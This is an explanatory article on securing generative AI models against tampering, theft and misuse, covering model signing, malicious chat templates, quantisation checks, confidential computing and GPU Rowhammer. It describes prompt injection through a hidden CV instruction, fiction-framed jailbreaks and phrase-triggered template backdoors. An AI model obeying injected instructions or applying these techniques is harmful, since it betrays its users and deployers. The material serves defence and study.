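# Protecting generative AI models and their outputs from tampering, and monitoring deployed systems for abuse

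## What is being protected, and from what

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio, video or computer code in response to a request. Each model contains a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a program runs the model on enormous quantities of examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the output is close to what the examples suggest it should be. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, and they determine how the model responds to any input.

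People can interfere with a generative AI system, for instance by altering its weights or slipping instructions into the text it processes. They can also use the system as its makers built it to do harm. These cases call for different protections at different places in the system, so it helps to follow one model from its training to the records of its use.

### One model, from training to logs

Suppose a developer trains a language model, and a recruitment firm uses it to read job applications, score them and write to the candidates. Most deployed systems have the same stages.

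Interference can begin before the model exists. Developers take much of their training text from the public web, and a published dataset is sometimes only a list of links. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, describes how an attacker could buy some of the web domains on such a list and replace their content. This is called poisoning, and one aim of it is to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Someone who planted a backdoor in the recruitment model could make it favour every application containing a certain phrase. Many firms also build on a model that somebody else trained, and that supplier could plant a backdoor more easily.

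Training produces one or more files that hold the model's weights. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, estimates that these files run to terabytes for the largest models. The developer stores the files, copies them to data centres and, if the model is open-weight, publishes them for anyone to download. A dishonest employee, an intruder in the storage system or someone who has taken over the developer's account on a download site could replace the files with altered ones or take a copy.

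Many operators run a quantised copy of the model, which stores each weight at lower numerical precision and so needs less memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 280 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Often a third party quantises the model and uploads the result, and could change the model's behaviour along the way. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker can also prepare a model that looks benign at full precision and becomes harmful once a common quantisation method has rounded its weights. Tests on the original model therefore give the recruitment firm limited assurance about the copy it runs.

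A server then loads the weights into its processors' memory, often in a cloud company's data centre. Anyone who administers that server, or has broken into it, could load a different model, copy the weights out of memory or read the applications as they pass through. The firm receives answers over a network and cannot directly check which model produced them.

The model receives a single stretch of text. It opens with the firm's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, followed by the recruiter's request, and includes the application itself. An agent is a model that runs in a loop and can call tools such as email, a browser or a shell. The model writes out a call, ordinary software carries it out and appends the result to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text until the task is finished. Every web page or message that a tool fetches therefore joins the same text as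 the firm's own instructions.

Anyone who can write something an AI agent will read can attack it without an account or a password. What the attacker gains depends on the agent's tools. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, equates the potential impact with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. For a recruitment agent with an email tool, that could mean sending every candidate's personal details to a stranger.

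The output travels further than anything else in the chain. Once the firm posts a generated picture in a job advertisement, anybody can crop it, edit it or pass it off as a photograph. Whoever does this gains by misleading people about where the picture came from. Two protections address this. A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, that records how the file was made and edited. A watermark is a signal hidden in the content that a matching detector can find. Competitors can also collect answers in bulk and train their own model on them, a process known as distillation, and so obtain part of what the developer paid for. Software can also act on the output. If the firm's website executes commands that the model wrote without human review, an attacker who can steer the answer can do damage well beyond the conversation.

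The last thing to protect is the provider's logs of requests, answers and tool calls. David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, and failed tool calls can reveal their early attempts. An insider or intruder who could delete log entries could hide those attempts. One who could read them would get the candidates' CVs and everything the recruiters had typed. Fuller logs make investigation easier but unavoidably make a leak worse.

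### Integrity and confidentiality

Integrity means that something has not been changed without authorisation, and confidentiality means that only authorised people can read it. An attacker can violate either one without violating the other. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, gave an example of each in 2024: someone might manipulate the weights of a model in a factory to disrupt production without stealing them, and an advanced thief might copy weights without altering the original file, so that the owner notices nothing.

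Sources use these terms somewhat differently. Vassilev and colleagues use "integrity violation" for any attack that forces an AI system to misperform in a way that suits the attacker. A hidden instruction in a job application violates integrity in this wider sense, even though no file on the server has changed.

Unlike most stolen secrets, which give the thief only knowledge, stolen weights give the thief a working model. RAND lists only two other requirements for using it. One is the computing power to generate answers, which costs very little compared with training. The other is the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights themselves.

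Once a thief has copied the weights, the developer's safeguards stop mattering for two reasons. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, explained both in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Monitoring runs on the developer's servers, and the thief's requests never pass through them. The copy keeps the refusals trained into the weights, but the thief can train them away. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that a provider's terms of service and usage logs do not carry over to models that people download and run themselves. A loss of confidentiality thus lets the thief alter the copy in ways the developer can neither see nor undo, while the original file stays intact and passes any check.

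A developer who publishes a model's weights chooses to give up control over the copies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to all users at once, whereas nobody can recall the copies of an open one. Once the weights are public, their confidentiality no longer matters, but their integrity does, because a firm that downloads the model wants the file the developer released and not an altered version.

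It is hard to say how often thieves have taken model weights. RAND knew of one leak of a model that was then among the most capable, and of a second leak that might qualify. Neither could be reversed. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. Both statements can be true if theft excludes leaks by people who already had the weights. Neither count would include copies that nobody noticed.

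### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash makes it practical to check the integrity of a very large file. It is a short value that a program computes from the file, typically a few dozen characters long whatever the file's size. If a single weight among billions changes, the hash changes too, and with a modern hash function nobody has a workable method of building a second file with the same hash. The calculation involves no secret, so anyone can repeat it. For web-scale training data, Vassilev and colleagues recommend that the provider of a dataset publish hashes and that those who download it check what they received against them, which exposes any page that has changed since its domain changed owners.

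Comparing a file with its published hash does not reveal tampering by someone who controls the download page, because they can replace both the file and the hash so that the two match.

A digital signature closes that gap with a pair of keys. The developer keeps one key secret and publishes the other. Signing software computes the hash of the weight file and combines it with the secret key to produce the signature, a value that only the holder of that key can make. The recruitment firm's software computes the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it. The check fails if the file has changed or was signed with another key. The firm still has to get the right public key from a source it trusts, and the developer has to protect the secret key.

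Model signing applies this procedure to weight files. It only ties a file to a key. If poisoned training data put a backdoor into the model before the developer signed it, the file will still pass every check. The signature does not hide the weights, so it does not help against copying. Because quantisation changes the stored numbers, the original signature does not cover a quantised copy. Whoever made that copy has to sign it, and the firm has to decide whether to trust that person as well.

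### Classifiers and their errors

Providers rely on classifiers to judge what a conversation is about, which hashes and signatures cannot do. A classifier is a model that assigns an exchange to a category, such as permitted or prohibited. It usually produces a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system flags the exchange, blocks it or sends it to a human reviewer.

Two figures describe how well this works. Recall is the share of real cases that the classifier catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier screens 100 prohibited exchanges and 100,000 harmless ones:

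| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prohibited exchanges | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless exchanges | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Recall is 90 divided by 100, or 90%, and the false-positive rate is 1,000 divided by 100,000, or 1%. Even at these rates, only 90 of the classifier's 1,090 flags are correct, about one in twelve, because harmless exchanges outnumber prohibited ones a thousand to one. If the false-positive rate fell to 0.1% and recall stayed the same, there would be 190 flags and nearly half would be correct. That difference can determine whether a provider can block exchanges automatically or has to pay people to review them first.

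Raising the threshold generally lowers both figures, so neither is informative alone. Recall also depends on which cases the tester chose. It will be lower against an attacker who keeps rewording a request until it gets through (a simple adaptive attack) than on a fixed list of examples.

### Injection, jailbreak and plain misuse

For defence, the important difference between "prompt injection" and a "jailbreak" is who is attacking whom, though people often use the terms interchangeably.

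In a prompt injection, a third party manipulates the system against its user. In David C's example, which fits the recruitment firm, a candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the application. The recruiter never sees the line, but the model processes it along with everything else. The attack is possible because a language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Programmers can solve a comparable problem in databases by passing data in a form that the database will never execute, but David C doubts that language models will ever have an equally complete remedy.

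In a jailbreak, the user manipulates the model. For example, a user asks for a program that steals passwords and the model refuses. The user then rewrites the request as a scene in a story, and the model writes working code. The victims are people outside the conversation.

Plain misuse does not require manipulating the model. For example, a user can ask for a courteous email in which a payroll department invites staff to confirm their bank details, then send it to thousands of strangers. The request may look legitimate because payroll departments do send such emails, and the harm comes from what the user does with the email.

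These differences determine which defences can work. Against an injection, the system can ask the recruiter to confirm before it sends anything, and the recruiter has every reason to refuse. Asking for confirmation is useless against a jailbreak, because the user is the attacker. In the payroll case, a classifier reading one exchange may find nothing to flag, and any evidence would be in the volume of requests, links between accounts or complaints from people who received the email.

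The categories overlap somewhat. Injected text can use the same wording as a jailbreak, and Vassilev and colleagues also call it "direct" prompt injection when the user's own input overrides the application's instructions. Reserving the term for attacks by third parties makes it clear whether the user is the attacker.

### Which protection is meant for which interference

| Interference | Protection meant to meet it |
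|---|---|
| An outsider plants harmful material in training data | Hashes for downloaded data; filtering and testing before release |
| Someone swaps or alters the weight file | A digital signature, which the operator checks before loading the file |
| An intruder or insider copies the weights | Access limits, encryption and hardware isolation |
| A server's administrator runs a different model or altered software | Attestation, a signed statement by the hardware of which software is running |
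| The holder of a copy retrains it to remove refusals | Training methods that make such retraining harder |
| A third party plants instructions in text that the model reads | Training and filtering against injection; limits on what an agent can do |
| A user jailbreaks the model | Refusal training; classifiers that screen individual exchanges |
| A user puts ordinary-looking answers to harmful use | Traffic analysis across many conversations and accounts |
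| A competitor collects answers to train its own model | Detection of bulk collection; limits on use |
| Someone misrepresents where generated content came from | Provenance records and watermarks |
| An insider or intruder reads or deletes logs | Access limits; storage that exposes later changes |

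## Signing model files and checking them before use

A downloaded model is usually a folder containing the weights, which take up nearly all the space, and smaller files that the model needs to work. One of these files holds the model's architecture settings, and another defines the tokenizer, which splits text into the numbered pieces that the model processes. There may also be a chat template, a short program that combines the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier answers into the single text that the model reads. A change to any of these files can change the model's answers, so a signature that covers only the weights is not enough to detect tampering with the others.

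### From a folder to a signature

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, introduced a common format for signing such folders. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works.

The signing program hashes every file and writes the results into a manifest, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes as a list of each file's path and hash. The program then signs the manifest, so one signature covers the whole folder. If someone alters the tokenizer, its hash no longer matches the manifest, and if they edit the manifest to match, the signature check fails. The signature goes into a separate file, so the publisher does not have to repackage the model.

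Anyone who steals a publisher's secret key can sign any file as that publisher. OMS supports ordinary keys and company certificates, as well as Sigstore, an open-source signing system that replaces the long-lived key with a login. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) outlines the procedure. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a GitHub account. A Sigstore service called Fulcio issues a short-lived certificate that ties this identity to a signing key. The program signs the manifest, and a public log called Rekor records the signature. The publisher no longer has to guard a key for years, but an attacker who takes over the account can still sign files as the publisher.

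The log is meant to expose such misuse. It is append-only, so its operator can add entries but cannot quietly remove or change them. Such logs generally rely on a Merkle tree, which *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) also uses to hash models. A program hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains at the top. To prove that the log contains an entry, the operator supplies the neighbouring hashes along the path from that entry to the top, and anyone can use them to recompute the top hash. In a log of a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes.

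A thief who signs through Sigstore therefore leaves a public trace, but someone has to look for it. The signing tool's documentation, PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, advises publishers to watch the log for unexpected uses of their identity.

To verify a download, the recruitment firm's software hashes every file again and compares the hashes with the manifest. It then checks the signature, the certificate and the proof that the log contains the entry. The firm also has to specify whose signature it expects. Otherwise an attacker could replace the whole folder and sign it from their own account, and every hash would match.

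### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has used OMS since March 2025 to sign the models it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It is less clear when the company began signing all of them. NVIDIA's guide *Model Signature Verification* states that the company signs every model published there, but a separate page of its documentation says that it had started signing models and aimed to eventually sign them all.

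According to that guide, NVIDIA's software for running models automatically compares downloaded files with stored checksums. To check the signature, the customer has to find the exact model version, download the signature and NVIDIA's certificate separately, and run another program. Many customers probably rely on the automatic check alone because checking the signature takes this extra work.

Google's open-source security team tried to make signing easier for publishers on Kaggle, a Google-owned site where people share models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which the site signs each model during upload, using the uploader's identity, and shows visitors whether the signature is valid. Publishers don't have to do anything extra, but they have to trust the site to sign what they actually uploaded.

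People redistribute GGUF model files on Hugging Face, the largest site for open-weight models, without signatures or records of how the files were made. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examined this format, which packs a model into one file and accounts for about 89.5% of the quantised models on the site.

Signing a model protects it only if the server checks the signature before loading the model. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) found that enforcing this on the serving side was still manual. Kliukovkin works on KServe, open-source software that runs models on clusters of servers. When KServe starts a model held in ordinary cloud storage, it downloads and loads whatever the storage returns. Kliukovkin proposed adding two checks at that point, and KServe's developers were still reviewing the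 proposal when the paper came out.

With pinning, the operator writes the expected hash into the server's configuration, and the server accepts only that version. A signature check is more flexible because the publisher can release an update without every operator having to change a hash, but it also accepts anything the publisher has ever signed. An attacker who controls the storage could put back an old version with a known flaw or supply a different model from the same publisher. Kliukovkin's design therefore also checks the model's name and, where available, its version.

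The server must not start if the model's signature is missing. An attacker who can replace the weights can as easily delete the signature beside them, and a server that only warned about a missing signature would load the altered model. Under this rule, the same attacker can keep the service offline by deleting the signature. Kliukovkin accepts that risk, which seems right for most uses because an outage is at least visible.

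The computing cost of hashing depends on when it happens. Kliukovkin timed downloads of a 140-gigabyte file, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each:

| Method | Time | Added time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Download without hashing | 2,220 seconds | – |
| Hash the file as it arrives | 2,220 seconds | under 0.1% |
| Download first, then hash | 3,407 seconds | 53% |

Hashing afterwards is slow because the file is too large to stay in memory, so the server has to read it from disk a second time. The test machine had a fairly slow disk, and with faster storage, less of the hashing time would probably overlap with reading the file. These figures also exclude the signature check, which may involve contacting Sigstore's servers but does not take longer for a larger model.

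A check at download cannot detect later changes to the stored copy. Gan and Ghodsi argue for checking a model before every use, citing an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. On an ordinary processor, hashing a model with 1.6 billion weights took up to 26 seconds. Their system hashes the model on the graphics processor during loading, up to 269 times faster than their baseline. Changes made after loading need protections that operate while the model runs.

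### Files that run code when opened

A signature check should also come before any other program opens the file, because some formats can run code as soon as they load.

Python's built-in format for saving objects, pickle, was for years the usual way to share models made with the PyTorch library. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Some of these instructions call functions chosen by whoever made the file. Loading a malicious pickle can therefore read the user's files or install other software before the model runs.

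Safetensors, a format developed at Hugging Face, stores no instructions, so loading a file does not run its author's code. The file starts with a header that gives the name, shape, numerical type and position of each block of weights. The numbers follow, and the loading program copies them into memory. The weights may still contain a backdoor from training.

GGUF also stores weights as plain numbers, but its chat template is a program, written in Jinja2, that the software runs each time it prepares text for the model. Fogel and colleagues recount that a flaw disclosed in 2024 in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, let a malicious template run any code on the user's machine. The library's developers fixed this by restricting what a template can do, but a restricted template can still control what text reaches the model.

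Hugging Face scans uploads for known malware and unsafe pickle instructions, among other things. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several GGUF models with malicious templates, and a completed scan of one raised no flag. None of the scanners looked for instructions to the model. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared. These were test uploads that the researchers later removed, so they show that a malicious file can get through but not how often criminals try.

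### Signed weights and an altered template

Suppose the recruitment firm downloads a model whose weights, tokenizer and chat template are in separate files, and the developer has signed only the weights. An attacker gains control of the download page and adds a few lines to the template so that it inserts an instruction to recommend the candidate whenever an application contains a certain phrase.

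| File | Covered by the signature | Changed by the attacker | Result of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | No | Hash matches |
| Tokenizer | No | No | No check |
| Chat template | No | Yes | No check |

The software correctly reports a valid signature, because the weights are exactly those the developer released. If the manifest had listed all three files, verification would have failed because the template's hash had changed.

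Fogel and colleagues measured the effect of such a change by altering the templates of 18 models from seven families and leaving the weights alone. When the trigger phrase appeared, the models' accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average. They found no measurable loss without the phrase, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the change. It added fewer than ten lines to templates that can run to hundreds.

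A GGUF file contains both the template and the weights, so a signature on the file covers both. This protects the firm only if the signer is honest. Volunteers often make the GGUF versions, and a dishonest volunteer could alter the template before signing.

Fogel and colleagues suggest extracting the template and comparing it with the developer's original. They doubt this would work across a whole platform, because many organisations customise their templates for good reasons and the comparison would flag every customised one. The check is more practical for a firm that uses a single model, since one person can read the few lines that differ.

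The same weakness extends to the software around the model. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, studied wrappers, the scripts that prepare a model's input and format its output, and the configuration files they read. They built pairs of these files in which the wrapper changed the output only if the wrapper contained a hidden marker and the configuration file held matching values. Someone inspecting either file alone would miss the condition that connects them. For safety, the change was a harmless banner added to the answer.

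In the main test of five models, the change reached the final output in 91% to 100% of cases without any defence, and in 75% to 82% of cases with a signature that covered the model but not the wrapper or the configuration. Partial signing should not get credit for that drop. Arif and colleagues say the change failed to reach the output because of how software displayed, parsed or filtered the answers, and they list partial signing among the defences that do not block the mechanism.

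A signature over the complete bundle blocks tampering with the wrapper or configuration, provided that the user's software checks both before running them. Arif and colleagues reason that any altered file would fail verification, but they did not measure this. Firms often write or adapt the wrapper themselves, and the developer's signature cannot cover those edits. The firm would therefore need to sign its finished bundle and have the server check that signature.

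### Whether a quantised copy matches its source

Quantised copies are harder to verify. Each needs a signature from whoever made it, but that signature only proves who published the copy, not that it is a faithful conversion of the original. The signature would still be valid if a volunteer had secretly made other changes during the conversion.

The obvious remedy is to repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already does this for ordinary software, and independent builders can reproduce over 96% of its packages exactly from the source code. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked how many popular quantised models could be checked this way. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluded two that had no GGUF weight file, and examined one representative file from each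 of the other 198.

To repeat a conversion exactly, a verifier needs the source weights, the quantisation program's version, any calibration data the publisher used, and a record of the build environment. Calibration data indicate how much each weight matters. The build environment means the type of processor, the compiler that turned the program's source code into machine instructions, and the compiler's settings.

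None of the 198 repositories supplied all four. The GGUF format has no standard field for the build environment, and no model description recorded it in full, although 19 gave the program version. The source weights and calibration data were available for 148 repositories, or for 111 if the repository itself had to contain the full-precision weights. The missing records therefore do not mean that nobody could reproduce the files.

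Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories with unusually good descriptions. They could match one using only the descriptions. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on x86 processors, the kind found in most PCs and servers, and five matched on ARM processors.

One missing setting was the precision used for each part of the model. A label such as "4-bit" is only approximate, since publishers often keep sensitive parts at higher precision. The finished file lists each part's precision, but the program's standard preset for that label does not reproduce these choices.

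The other setting determines how the processor rounds. To calculate a × b + c, it can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or it can combine the two steps and round once. The results occasionally differ in the last digit. Quantisation divides the weights into small blocks, stores each block as short codes, and searches for a scale, the number by which to multiply those codes. When two scales are almost equally good, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen, and with it the stored codes. On x86 the default build already rounded in the required way, so only the ARM builds needed a different setting.

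The eighth file came from an older version of the program that tailored itself to the machine that built it, and none of the six configurations Liu and Tsai tried produced a match. On ARM, two more files differed only in how they stored blocks of zeros, which changes the hash but has no effect on the model.

Calibration data have to come from the publisher. Liu and Tsai recalculated one set from the same text, and none of the 186 entries exactly matched the original. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but using the recalculated data changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights.

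Fixing the rounding would have little effect on model quality. In a test on one model, the setting that made ARM and x86 results match changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 10.744 to 10.750, which is within the margin of error. In September 2026, the setting was still not the default in llama.cpp, the program Liu and Tsai tested.

One recommendation is that whoever quantises a model should sign a manifest of everything that went into the conversion. Independent builders could then repeat the conversion and publish their results in a transparency log, so that ordinary users would not have to repeat it themselves. This would expose a volunteer who altered the model during conversion. It would not help if the developer had prepared the original weights to become harmful when quantised, because an honest conversion would reproduce the harmful copy exactly.

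A bill of materials is an inventory of what went into a product. Software makers commonly use two standards for it, SPDX and CycloneDX, and CycloneDX has a version for machine learning that lists a model's components. An inventory can help a firm find out which of its systems contain a faulty component, but as *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* notes, it does not prove which site distributed the file. Liu and Tsai found that the machine learning version of CycloneDX also does not require the calibration data or the build environment. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, goes further by recording hashes of the source weights, the quantised file and the quantisation tool. A hash can identify the tool, but it does not contain the instructions for building an equivalent one on another machine.

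### Why approximate checks fall short

If legitimate conversions differ slightly, a verifier could tolerate small differences and look only for suspicious ones. Liu and Tsai tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights. A verifier who did not know the build environment would have to tolerate so much variation that an attacker could hide about two million small, scattered changes. A few well-chosen changes also passed all three of their statistical tests, and in one case the altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

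Another shortcut is to reproduce only a random sample of the file, assuming that the conversion can be repeated exactly. If an attacker has altered m of a file's N blocks, one random check misses the alteration with probability 1 − m/N. The chance that k independent checks find at least one altered block is

P = 1 − (1 − m/N)^k

If 10 of 10,000 blocks have been altered, each check has a 99.9% chance of missing them. The verifier needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding an altered block if it can pick the same block twice, or about 2,600 if it never repeats a block.

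Sampling works worst against small, targeted changes, the kind a careful attacker would make. If an attacker alters only one of 10,000 blocks, the verifier must check 9,500 different blocks for a 95% chance of finding it. The verifier also needs genuine source weights for comparison. If the source file has only a single hash, the verifier must download the whole file to confirm the weights, and by then it makes more sense to repeat the whole conversion.

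## Protecting weights in storage and while the model runs

A signature lets the recruitment firm detect an altered file, but it does not stop anyone from copying the weights off a server or changing them after the firm has loaded them. Encryption protects a stored file fairly well, but protecting weights in use is harder because the processor needs them in readable form to run the model.

### Fewer people and fewer copies

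RAND's 2024 study lists 38 ways to steal weights, from attacks on unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Many of them rely on someone's legitimate access, so a developer can make theft harder by giving fewer people access and keeping fewer copies.

Most researchers need to use or adapt a model but seldom need to read the weight file itself. RAND recommends that they work through a narrow software interface that runs the model and returns the results without giving them access to the weights. Sensitive operations should require approval from more than one person, so that a dishonest employee, or an intruder with one employee's password, cannot copy the file alone.

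The specialists RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND thinks better interfaces would ease the conflict, since people could keep working with a model without being able to copy it.

These protections help little if there are copies of the weights elsewhere. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that AI companies still sometimes kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, but expected them to move the weights entirely into data centres.

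The people with access include contractors. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used access given to a contractor to reach Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected users. Unauthorised use of a model is a lesser loss than theft of its weights, because the developer can cut off access once it notices.

### Encryption and limits on outgoing data

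Encryption at rest stores the weights in a scrambled form that nobody can read without a key. RAND recommends keeping the keys in a dedicated key management system. A thief who takes a disk or a backup then gets nothing usable. An intruder who controls a server with permission to fetch the key can still get the weights, because that server has to decrypt them to run the model.

The intruder then has to get a very large file out of the building. A language model's answers are tiny compared with its weights, so the developer can cap outgoing data at a rate that customers barely notice. As an invented example, suppose a group of servers sends customers 1.9 megabytes of text a second, and a device on its only outgoing connection caps the total at 2 megabytes a second. An intruder using the remaining 0.1 megabytes a second would need nearly four months to send out a one-terabyte file. Quantising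 the weights from 16 bits to 4 first would cut that to about one month, but would make the model somewhat worse.

RAND suggests enforcing the cap in hardware, so that an intruder who controls the server's software cannot raise it. Its specialists argued heatedly about this measure too. Some considered it extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought it ineffective and damaging to legitimate use. Part of the disagreement may arise because a service that generates video needs far more outgoing capacity than one that generates text.

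Anthropic's ASL-3 Standard is a tier of protections in the company's safety policy. The measures Anthropic reported for it in May 2025 included limits on outgoing bandwidth and two-person authorisation. The security part of the standard was meant to protect weights from non-state attackers. Bandwidth limits don't stop someone from physically removing a disk, so RAND also calls for guards, locked data centres and searches for unauthorised devices.

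### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses processor features to keep a program's memory private from the machine's administrators. Intel's version, TDX, isolates a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one) from the cloud company's controlling software. NVIDIA supports confidential computing on its Hopper and Blackwell graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of a model's calculations.

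The developer stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key on a separate key server. Designs differ in detail, but the exchange generally goes like this:

1. The cloud server starts a protected virtual machine. The processor hashes the firmware and software as they load, and these hashes become the machine's measurements.
2. Software inside the virtual machine creates a new pair of keys and asks the key server for access. The key server replies with a random number that it has never used before.
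3. The processor produces a report containing the measurements, the random number and the new public key, and signs it with a secret key tied to that chip. The GPU signs a report of its own.
4. The key server uses the manufacturers' certificates to check that both signatures come from genuine chips. It also checks the random number and compares the measurements with those of software the developer has approved.
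5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weight key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. Only software inside that virtual machine can decrypt it.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its private memory and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted connection.

If an administrator loads altered software, the measurements change and the key server does not release the key. Replaying an old report from unaltered software also fails, because that report contains the wrong random number.

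With this arrangement, the developer has to trust fewer parties, but still quite a few. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) treat the cloud company's operating system, storage and network as untrusted, but they still have to trust the processor, the GPU, the hardware that signs the reports and the organisations that issue certificates. The developer also has to trust the approved software, because attestation identifies a program only by its hash. An approved program with a flaw that leaks weights will pass every check. Anyone who can change the list of approved software can also obtain the key, so it makes sense to require two people's approval for changes to that list too.

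Spoczynski and Melara name three ways to defeat attestation: compromising firmware, imitating the hardware, and extracting the signing keys by observing signals such as power use or timing. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed equipment costing under $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD machines, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with one of those signing keys can forge a report for an unprotected machine, and the key server will send that machine the key that decrypts the weights. The researchers showed that the attack also undermined NVIDIA's confidential computing.

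TEE.fail requires physical access to a server, so a remote intruder cannot use it. It matters a lot to a developer that rents machines in someone else's building, because staff there are among the people confidential computing is supposed to keep out. The developer still needs guards and locked racks, and needs to know where the chip that signed an attestation report is located.

In mid-2024, RAND's specialists overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, but RAND judged that it was not yet ready for production. Confidential computing does not prevent someone from imitating the model by collecting its answers, because the answers have to leave the protected machine.

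### How weights can change in memory

Graphics memory stores each bit as a small electrical charge. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes it many times a second. Rapidly rereading one row of cells can drain the charge from nearby rows before the next refresh and turn a 0 into a 1, or the reverse. This effect, known as Rowhammer, lets a program alter data that it has no permission to write.

Researchers had studied Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for over a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced it on a separate graphics card. They spent about 30 hours testing each of four banks, or sections, of memory on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, and flipped eight bits in total. The same tests flipped no bits on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory, or on an RTX 3080 laptop GPU.

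Eight flips in several days sounds harmless, but one is enough if it lands in the wrong place. The models in the test stored each weight as a 16-bit number, made up of a sign bit s, a five-bit exponent e and a ten-bit fraction m. For ordinary values the weight is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

Changing the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates the calculations that depend on it.

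The attack assumed that the attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU, as some cloud services allow, and that error correction was off. Lin and colleagues arranged for the victim's weights to occupy a memory cell that they knew would flip. They tried four of the flips on five image-recognition models, made 50 attempts for each model and flip, and reported the worst result. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit. One of these reduced the models' average accuracy from 71.3% to 0.08%, and the most accurate model fell from 80.3% to 0.08%. Random guessing among the models' 1,000 categories would have scored about 0.1%. The other two flips hit the fraction and made almost no difference.

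Lin and colleagues cite earlier work on ordinary processors in which flipping chosen bits planted a backdoor. This would be much harder to notice than damage that makes a model get everything wrong. They did not try to plant a backdoor on the GPU.

Renting a whole GPU prevents this attack, which depends on sharing the GPU with another tenant. NVIDIA's confidential computing also prevents sharing by assigning each GPU to a single protected virtual machine.

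### Error-correcting memory and its limits

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware detect whether the data have changed. On cards like the A6000, it probably adds one check byte to every 16 bytes of data. It can repair one flipped bit in each group and detect two. With three or more, it may "correct" the data to a wrong value without reporting an error.

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory would have stopped GPUHammer, which produced only single-bit flips. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues found that ECC used about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. That seems acceptable for a shared card, but ECC was off by default, and some cloud companies let customers turn it off.

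A year later, the same protection looked much weaker. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) improved the attack in *GPUThor* and tested it on four workstation cards, including the A6000. With error correction off, bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000 rose from 16 in GPUHammer to about 114,000. Across the four cards, they found 387 places where two bits flipped in the same 16-byte group and two places where three bits did.

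With error correction on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one made the card unusable until a reset. Lin and colleagues also used errors of this kind to gain full control of the host computer from an ordinary user account. Preparation took about four days and the final step under two minutes. An attacker with this control can read and write graphics memory at will, so a memory fault can expose the weights to theft as well as tampering.

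These results come from one generation of workstation cards. The attack flipped no bits on the newer cards the team tested, or on cards with high-bandwidth memory, which is used in the data-centre GPUs that run the largest models. Lin and colleagues think those cards may still be vulnerable, because some have error correction inside the memory chip that can hide single flips, and a future attack might suit their design better.

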